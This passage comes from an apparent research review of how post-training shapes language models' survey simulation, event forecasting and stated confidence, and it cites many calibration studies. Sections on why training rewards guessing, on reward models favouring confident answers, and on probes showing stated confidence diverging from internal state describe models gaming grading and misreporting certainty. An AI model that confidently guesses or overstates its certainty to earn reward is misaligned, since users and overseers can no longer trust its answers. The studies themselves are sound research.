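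Less common answers do disappear in practice. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) cites a test by Verasight in which about 3% of real respondents answered "don't know" to questions about US politics, while the models almost never did. The error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump. Verasight has a commercial interest in showing that simulations fail, but Hu and colleagues also found that models were worse at simulating specific groups than whole populations. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1.2 points).

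A researcher who tests a draft questionnaire on a model may miss a confusing question if the model never answers "don't know". A policymaker may mistake a large majority for unanimity, or fail to notice that opposition has grown from 3% to 8%. Asking the model for percentages can restore the missing answers to the totals, but it doesn't show whether the people who can't apply online also live far from a benefits office. Bang and colleagues recommend keeping full human samples for research into how answers to different questions are related, for important individual questions, and for populations with little presence online.

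## Forecasting future events

Forecasting is a stricter test of a model's probabilities than estimating survey results, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. Whether post-training harms forecasts depends on the training. A general assistant learns to forecast only as a by-product of other training. Some developers instead train models specifically to forecast, using thousands of questions whose outcomes are now known.

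Papers on such trained forecasters often call the model they began with the "base model". In the studies below, that model had already been post-trained, so we call it the "starting model" here. Comparing it with the trained forecaster measures only the effect of the last step of post-training.

### Base models and their assistants

Direct comparisons between true base models and their assistants are rare, and the best one comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used 200 abstracts of recent studies, each paired with a version that reported a different result. A model's choice was the version to which it assigned the higher probability. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for human experts. Across six pairs of models, the base versions beat the chat or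 instruction-tuned versions by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points.

This is evidence that post-training slightly weakens prediction, but the test suits base models because they were trained to judge how probable a passage is. It also measured only which result a model favoured, without requiring the model to state a probability.

In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote time series as text, had models continue each one many times, and used the spread of the continuations as the forecast. They found that GPT-4's uncertainty was less well calibrated than that of the older GPT-3, and thought RLHF was probably the cause. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because GPT-3 isn't GPT-4's base model and GPT-4 also splits numbers into tokens in a way that makes arithmetic harder.

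Base models may not give well-calibrated forecasts, although many people expect them to because pre-training rewards accurate probabilities. When a base model writes "70%", it is predicting which number a writer would put there. If writers are overconfident, a perfect predictor of their text will write overconfident forecasts. A reader named Sune made this argument in a comment on *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023), and suggested that a fairer test would be to have the model continue a story many times and count how often the event happens. OpenAI's GPT-4 calibration plots don't show whether written forecasts are calibrated, because they use the probabilities the model assigned to answer letters, not percentages it wrote.

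### How general assistants forecast

dynomight asked GPT-4 about 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on future events. GPT-4 was overconfident. Events that it gave a 20% chance happened 35% to 40% of the time, and events that it gave an 80% chance happened 60% to 75% of the time. Some of the questions were unanswerable, including one that read only "stonk".

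Later assistants did better. ForecastBench, which asks about events still undecided at the time, tested several in summer 2024. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites Brier scores of 0.133 for GPT-4o and 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median forecast of a group from the general public scored 0.121, and a group of top human forecasters scored 0.096. Scores improved with pre-training compute and with how highly people rated the assistants in general use, so these results can't isolate the effect of post-training.

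Recent results are mixed. In October 2026, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reported tests of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. The models read up to 16 related experimental results and gave the probability that another experiment, which they couldn't see, supported the hypothesis. Both did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

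The models still gave a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about three quarters of the time, but their probabilities were too low overall. The paper calls this underconfidence, although a model that forecasts 10% when the true frequency is 40% is overconfident that the answer is no. The low forecasts may have been reasonable in general but unsuited to this test, because half of the test's hypotheses were true by design, while most drugs presumably don't affect most genes. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking of the hypotheses.

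*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, November 2026) reports an audit of forecasts for 675 late-stage cancer trials. Four assistants estimated the probability that each trial would run to completion, and 75% of the trials did. The baseline used the completion rate among earlier trials, 84%, as its forecast for every trial.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
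|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Constant forecast of 84% | 0.193 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.148 |

DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 in 85% of the trials. A forecaster who gives only those two answers has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so it must be right about 81% of the time to match the constant forecast. DeepSeek's answers did contain useful information, as the last column shows. The rescaling multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by one number, as a temperature does, and adds another. Fezzi fitted both numbers on half of the trials and applied them to the other half.

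DeepSeek's answers also varied from one run to the next. For 150 of the trials, Fezzi asked it the same question six times. In 21% of those trials, it answered 0 on at least one run and 100 on another. Repeated answers revealed the model's uncertainty, which a user who asked only once would not have seen.

The good scores in this audit overstate how well the models forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that a test on past events can give away the answer, and both occurred here. First, the inputs can reveal it. For a trial that stopped early, the registry lists the number of patients enrolled before it stopped, which is often well below the plan. Second, the models can remember it. Given only a trial's design, they recalled its exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. The models ranked trials much less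 accurately on 136 other trials, whose outcomes became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Claude ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 72% of the time, down from 90%, and DeepSeek did so only 57% of the time.

Neither study tested a base model, so neither can show whether post-training caused these errors. They show that not all assistants are overconfident. Given the same trials and prompts, one model gave almost nothing but certainties, while three others gave useful probabilities.

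### What a flat yes costs

Suppose a factory manager asks whether a part will arrive by Friday, and the best forecast is a 70% chance that it will. A late part would stop production and cost $100,000, but the manager can order a backup for $20,000. Without the backup, the expected loss is 30% of $100,000, or $30,000, so the backup is worth buying.

If the model only says that yes, the part will arrive on time, the manager has no reason to buy the backup. The answer is right 70% of the time, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. But the manager needed to know whether the risk of delay was above 20%, the point at which the backup pays for itself. The backup is worth buying if the chance of on-time arrival is 70% but not if it is 95%, and the manager can't tell from a yes which it is.

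### Rewarding a forecast after the event

To train a forecaster, developers collect questions that have already been resolved and show the model only news from before a cut-off date. The model reasons and then writes a probability. The reward is usually minus the Brier score or minus the log loss, both of which are proper scores. A plain right-or-wrong reward is not proper. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that such a reward can worsen calibration because it treats a confident error the same as a cautious one.

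The model makes several forecasts for each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose it forecasts both 70% and 90% for a kind of event that happens 70% of the time. When the event happens, the 90% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.08 (0.01 against 0.09). When it doesn't, the 90% forecast is worse by 0.32 (0.81 against 0.49). Over ten such questions, the event happens in seven on average, so the 90% forecast gains 0.56 and loses 0.96. Training over many questions therefore favours 70%, even though no single outcome can show that 70% was right.

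Standard GRPO undoes this by subtracting the group's average reward and then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two forecasts in the group, every win and every loss then counts the same. The 90% forecast wins seven times and loses three, so training now favours it, and by the same logic it favours 99% over 90%. The proper score has become something like credit for matching the outcome. The same thing happens in larger groups when the forecasts are close together, because the standard deviation scales with the differences between their rewards.

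Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a toy model to predict the frequencies of 20 kinds of event. With standard GRPO, the model forecast 1%, the lowest value available, for every event with a true frequency below one half, and 99%, the highest, for every event above it. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the model learned the true frequencies almost exactly.

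They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using experimental results and a log-score reward. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 with GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation. PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't do this division, also gave about 0.04. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in all four cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the difference in calibration.

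The same drift appeared in forecasts of world events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. This share alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because some events are very likely or very unlikely. But the model gave a probability of zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference with the French president, which was unlikely but clearly possible.

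Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the model began to mix Chinese into its English and write fragments of gibberish. The researchers then penalized gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. A version trained with these penalties on about 110,000 questions, most of them machine-generated, produced less gibberish, and 13.1% of its forecasts were extreme. The researchers also showed the model the questions in date order and each only once, because it could learn the outcomes themselves on a second pass.

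Developers often limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the log score finite. The limit prevents absolute certainty but does little else to discourage overconfidence, since a model can still answer 99.9% every time.

Forecasts can also become too confident as a model researches a single question. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) followed a GRPO-trained forecaster as it gathered evidence on 229 ForecastBench questions. Its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. On 126 Polymarket-style questions, however, research improved its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.153.

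### Results of training on outcomes

All proper scores reward honest probabilities in theory, but in practice the choice of score can affect what a model learns. In August 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five proper scores in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions drawn from the news and tested it on 965 others. They changed only the reward between runs, and left out both the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty.

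| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Chance of ranking a "yes" event above a "no" event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8), stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8), stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

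All five rewards improved the Brier score and calibration, but the last one barely improved calibration. Most of the events in the test were unlikely, and this reward is almost the same for a forecast of 2% as for one of 10%, so it did little to train the model to distinguish them. The differences among the other four were small. When the researchers repeated the training three times with the log and Brier rewards, the average Brier scores were 0.165 and 0.166. The log reward still gave better calibration on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, though one of its runs did worse than one of the Brier runs.

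Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and training moved the forecasts towards lower probabilities. The researchers estimate that correcting this kind of systematic bias accounted for about three fifths of the gain under both the log and Brier rewards. The models became only slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Lee and colleagues had warned that a forecaster can earn rewards without learning to reason well. One way is to learn how often news questions resolve to yes.

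Calibration also improved on questions that people had written for another purpose. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (January 2026) trained Qwen3-32B with a log-score reward on 5,120 machine-generated questions, using a separate model to determine the outcomes from later news. They tested the trained model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 0.179, and its ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104. It also beat a model seven times its size, which had a Brier score of 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the starting model improved its Brier score slightly but made its ECE worse, so random variation between answers did not fully explain its poor calibration.

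Most of the researchers behind these results work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that builds tools for generating such questions, so independent tests are especially valuable. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (October 2026) described a forecaster that learned to search for its own evidence. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. On 265 later questions, it scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost.

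This is a limited victory, because always answering 50% would have beaten both. The test used only questions on which the market price was between 10% and 90%, and the models could not see the price. The market scored 0.189. When the models could see the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215.

Training improved the forecaster's calibration more than its rank among models. Its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any of the four commercial models in the test. The trained model also gave a forecast for nearly all of the questions, up from 79% before training, and used fewer searches. The reward directly encouraged it to give forecasts, because giving none earned less than a forecast of 50%.

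Outcome training has worked in narrower fields too. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), it cut the ECE of supply-chain disruption forecasts from 0.174 to 0.053. On the biological hypotheses that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast poorly, versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained with proper scores beat a constant 50% forecast in all three areas of biology tested. Rescaling the untrained models' forecasts made them almost as well calibrated as those of the trained versions, but training also improved the ranking of the hypotheses, which rescaling couldn't do.

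Better probabilities then helped to choose experiments. Software used the trained model's forecasts to calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most, and its first pick yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by a model asked directly. The trained model did no better than the others when asked to choose directly, so the benefit came from calculating with the probabilities, as it did with the backup order.

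Post-training can therefore create calibration as well as destroy it, if the reward is a proper score and the algorithm doesn't distort that score. Some of the improvement may only repair damage from earlier post-training, since none of these studies measured the original base model. The skill also transfers only partly to new subjects. In the biology study, a model trained on two of the three areas remained calibrated on the third, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not hold up. Even the calibration may have transferred only because half of the hypotheses in each area were true. A forecaster trained on news questions, of which about a quarter resolve to yes, could still be badly wrong about disasters that happen once in a hundred years.

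## Stating how sure a model is

A general assistant usually answers a factual question without giving a probability. The user can ask how sure the model is, but the reply is only one of several things that might count as the model's credence, the degree of belief it makes sense to attribute to the model.

### Four measures of credence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

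Suppose another model reasons about the same question and answers 3 July. A researcher could measure its confidence in that date in four ways, which might give results like these invented ones.

| Measure | How to get it | Result for 3 July |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability the network gives the date at the moment it writes its answer | 99% |
| Frequency | Ask the question 100 times and count how often the answer is 3 July | 8% |
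| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is and read the number it writes | 85% |
| Probe | Apply a small classifier to the network's internal activity | 5% |

These numbers may all be correct measurements. The token probability is high because the model's reasoning has already named the date. The frequency is low because the reasoning reaches other dates on other runs. The stated confidence is also generated text, so it depends on what training has taught the model to write after such a question. The probe is a separate classifier that researchers trained on the network's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right.

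Token probability and frequency measure how likely the model is to write an answer. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same false answer in all 100 attempts. Only the stated number and the probe's output estimate whether the answer is true.

Frequency also depends on the temperature. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* asked a forecasting model each of 296 questions ten times at a range of temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. The model's accuracy stayed near 37% and its stated confidence near 50%. Frequency therefore overstated accuracy at low temperatures and understated it at high ones.

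### Calibration and honesty

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, and honest if it matches the model's internal credence. Suppose we could read that credence directly, and it was 60% for a group of questions that the model answers correctly 80% of the time. An output of "60%" would be honest but underconfident, while "80%" would be calibrated but not honest.

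The second case could arise if training taught the model to write "80%" after trivia questions regardless of its internal state. A program that replaced every "95%" in a model's answers with "80%" could have the same effect. Users would get better-calibrated numbers but would learn nothing more from them about what was happening inside the model.

An answer key is enough to test calibration, but testing honesty also requires a measure of the model's internal state, and the four measures can give different results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that tests of stated confidence don't separate whether the model internally registers its uncertainty from whether it states that uncertainty accurately.

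### Stated confidence after instruction tuning

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that when models trained with RLHF were asked to state their confidence, the numbers they gave were often better calibrated than their token probabilities, which post-training had distorted. Later work found that stated confidence also tends to be too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty.

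Newer tests of small models don't reproduce the advantage. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model picked the option it gave the highest probability, then stated the probability that this choice was right. In the nine tests of tuned models, the stated probabilities had a higher ECE than the answer probabilities eight times and an equal ECE once.

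Tuning did move the results in the direction Tian and colleagues' finding suggests. It made the answer probabilities less calibrated in all nine comparisons but improved the calibration of the stated numbers in six. The results for Llama 3.1 8B illustrate this pattern. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Question set | Accuracy, base / tuned | Average stated confidence, base / tuned | ECE of stated confidence, base / tuned |
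|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82% / 82% | 49% / 90% | 0.330 / 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71% / 76% | 47% / 91% | 0.240 / 0.159 |
| MMLU | 64% / 68% | 48% / 92% | 0.166 / 0.237 |

The base model's stated confidence was much too low. Tuning raised it to about 91% on every set, although the tuned model's accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Calibration improved on the easier sets, where 91% was closer to the model's accuracy than the base model's 48% had been, but got worse on MMLU. The ECE of the tuned model's stated confidence is almost exactly the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so the better scores are weak evidence that it had learned to judge its own answers.

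Tuning may also make repeated samples less informative, because similar explanations provide less independent support for an answer than varied ones. Proskurina and colleagues had each model explain its chosen answer five times, and in all nine comparisons the explanations were more alike in wording after tuning.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found a worse result for instruction tuning, using a harder test. They asked six pairs of base and tuned models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, how confident they were in each of the four options of MMLU questions. The ECE of the stated percentages was higher for the tuned model in every pair, and averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones. The test is harder because three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that states 90% confidence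 in every option is overconfident by 65 points on average. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen, which is right much more often.

### Greater confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether confidence depends on who gives the answer. They showed each tuned model a question and an answer, presenting the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

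Average confidence was higher for answers attributed to the model itself, by 16 points with the first method, 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, including school mathematics, where the average gaps were between 10 and 20 points.

The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's reply, so confidence rose even for options the model would probably not have picked. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user.

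Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that when an answer appears in a model's own reply, the model treats it as one it must have had a reason to give. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, because one used the phrase "your answer" and the other "the answer". Whatever the cause, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that stated confidence simply reports an internal credence, because the question and the answer were the same in both cases and a credence in the answer shouldn't have changed.

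The bias also suggests a simple remedy. A user can paste the model's answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be correct. In the MMLU tests, presenting answers this way lowered the ECE of stated percentages by an average of 0.18, although the models remained overconfident.

### Why training rewards guessing

Some false answers begin in pre-training. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, a model can't work it out from a general pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of such facts, that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Saying "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but a base model is trained to imitate text in which people often state dates.

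Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it should, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

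Their argument is about incentives, and they didn't train models under different grading rules to test it. The argument applies most directly to RLVR, where the same right-or-wrong score is the training reward.

They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

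p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is zero when p = t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that would make guessing worthwhile at any chance above two thirds.) At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

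Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model's ability to respond correctly to every threshold. The model has to give the most useful answer that it is confident enough in to meet the threshold, but it doesn't have to write a probability. If asked for the birthday, it might say "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a day. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, calls tests that announce their penalties "open-rubric" evaluations.

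Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model guesses, but not why it says it is 95% sure, because the grade ignores stated confidence. Learned reward models may explain the overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) found that reward models used in RLHF often scored confident answers higher whether or not they were correct. A language model trained against such a reward model gets a higher reward for sounding sure.

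RLHF can also worsen the calibration of token probabilities on mathematics problems. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a standard reward model, and ECE rose for both models on both sets of problems. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.43 to 0.51 for one model and from 0.12 to 0.18 for the other. Accuracy fell by 7 and 3 points, so part of the increase in ECE came from worse answers. The researchers also tried a reward based on the model's confidence in its answers, without checking whether the answers were right. With PPO, this slightly improved calibration for one model and slightly worsened it for the other.

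### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Proper scores can train honest-looking probabilities for forecasts, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the same idea to questions with known answers. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer and then states a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

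c − (q − c)²

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

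Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. If the log score replaced the Brier term in the full reward, a model could again do better by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would receive 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score can work if the reward for correctness is large enough, but the log score is unbounded.

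They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in two separate experiments, one on mathematics and one on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which had pushed trained forecasters towards 0% and 100%.

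| Model | Accuracy on the trained task | ECE on the trained task | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (HotpotQA experiment) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Base (mathematics experiment) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
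| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR on both trained tasks and far better calibrated. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model had an ECE of 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by always claiming 100% confidence. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. The RLVR model still had a lower ECE than the base model, but only because more of its answers were right.

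The base model's stated confidence was already badly calibrated. Some of the error may come from its trouble following the requested format, since the researchers sometimes had to prompt it again for a number. But the results fit the earlier point that base models imitate the confidence of writers, and they show that post-training can produce calibrated statements that the base model didn't make.

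Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the discussion of its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to add such a discussion lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The calibration transferred only partly. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's ECE was still large, at 0.21 to 0.25, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers on different attempts. In mathematics, a second model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), although running two models takes more compute. All the experiments started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The reward compares stated confidence only with outcomes, so it trains calibration directly and honesty at most as a side effect.

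### What a probe can read

The July 2026 study *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used probes to compare a model's statements with its internal state. Its main subject was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which had already been trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. The researchers recorded the model's activations as it reasoned and, without changing the model, trained a small classifier on them to predict whether each forecast would turn out right.

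On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. But the probe was no better at distinguishing correct forecasts from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for the stated confidence.

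The title is therefore too strong for this model. The model's stated numbers already separated right forecasts from wrong ones as well as the probe did, and only their scale was off. The probe had learned the right scale from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Rescaling the stated numbers on the same data might have worked just as well.

The results for GLM-4.5-Air are better evidence that a model contains information missing from its stated confidence. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, against 0.691 for the stated confidence, and its ECE was 0.102, against 0.255. The probe's AUROC advantage remained after the researchers removed cases where the model had written a probability partway through its reasoning. For a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was much better calibrated than the stated confidence, but its AUROC advantage was no longer statistically clear after a similar check.

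On competition mathematics, a probe also identified Qwen3-8B's correct answers better than the other measures did, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752 for the best alternative. After training designed to improve the model's stated confidence, the gap narrowed, with the probe at 0.929 and the best alternative at 0.865. The rescaled stated confidence was then slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. Training can evidently bring a model's stated confidence closer to what a probe can read from the model.

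A probe's output isn't necessarily the model's credence either, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. The researchers tested whether the probe's output was connected to the forecast by removing one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated forecast by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would from ordinary random variation. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The probe therefore picked up changes that didn't appear in the reasoning, though such omissions aren't evidence that the model intended to deceive.

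Reasoning also had little effect on the forecaster's stated confidence. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning, its stated confidence was nearly the same as when it reasoned, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the test questions, and two thirds of its answers matched its usual ones. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. So a long discussion of the evidence before a forecast is a poor reason to trust its stated confidence.

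### How often current models guess

Outside testers can measure whether a commercial model declines to answer when it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced, does this. Artificial Analysis is an independent benchmarking firm. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

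hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined or only partly answered)

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 10% chance on each of 40 others. If it answers only the first group, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is then 13%, because it answered 6 of the 46 questions it didn't get right. If it answers everything, it gets 58 right and 42 wrong, and the rate is 100%. A test that counts only right answers would give the second policy a higher score. Even a sensible model's rate won't be zero, because an answer with a 90% chance of being right is sometimes wrong.

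Artificial Analysis reported that leading models differed widely in how often they guessed on questions they couldn't answer correctly. In late October 2026, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

All four models are post-trained assistants, yet the highest guessing rate is about 15 times the lowest, and even Google's two models differ by a factor of almost three. The rates should be similar if post-training had a fixed tendency to make models guess, so guessing must depend heavily on how developers train each model. A low rate is clearly possible after post-training. We can't tell from these figures whether post-training raised or lowered any model's rate, because the base versions aren't public. The comparison is also imperfect because the models ran at different effort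 settings and each rate covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

The firm's main score for the test is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%, and a model can do well on it while guessing often. In the same earlier results, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43, one point below the top. It must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. With a 75% threshold, which deducts 3 points for each wrong answer,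 the same answers would score 67 − 72 = −5, slightly worse than declining every question.

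## Restoring varied output by prompting and fine-tuning

A different prompt should recover variety that post-training left in the weights but that ordinary requests fail to bring out. If the variety is gone from the weights, only further training or a return to the base model will help. Yun and colleagues got more varied answers just by leaving out the chat template, so at least some of the variety is recoverable without training.

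### Asking for several answers at once

When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three gave the same one. Their remedy, verbalized sampling, has three steps:

1. The prompt asks for several possible answers, usually five, each with a probability.
2. It tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution, or only from answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10.
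3. The user keeps the whole list, or a program draws one answer from it, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

Suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 0.9, so the program divides each by 0.9 to get 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. It then uses ordinary software to generate a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the first answer if the number is below 0.56, the second if it is between 0.56 and 0.89, and the third otherwise.

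Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to every request, but that the typical response depends on what the prompt asks for. The model answers "tell me a joke" with one particular joke and "tell me five jokes" with a list of different jokes. If asked for a distribution, it should produce something close to the one it learned in pre-training, even if typicality bias has narrowed its single answers.

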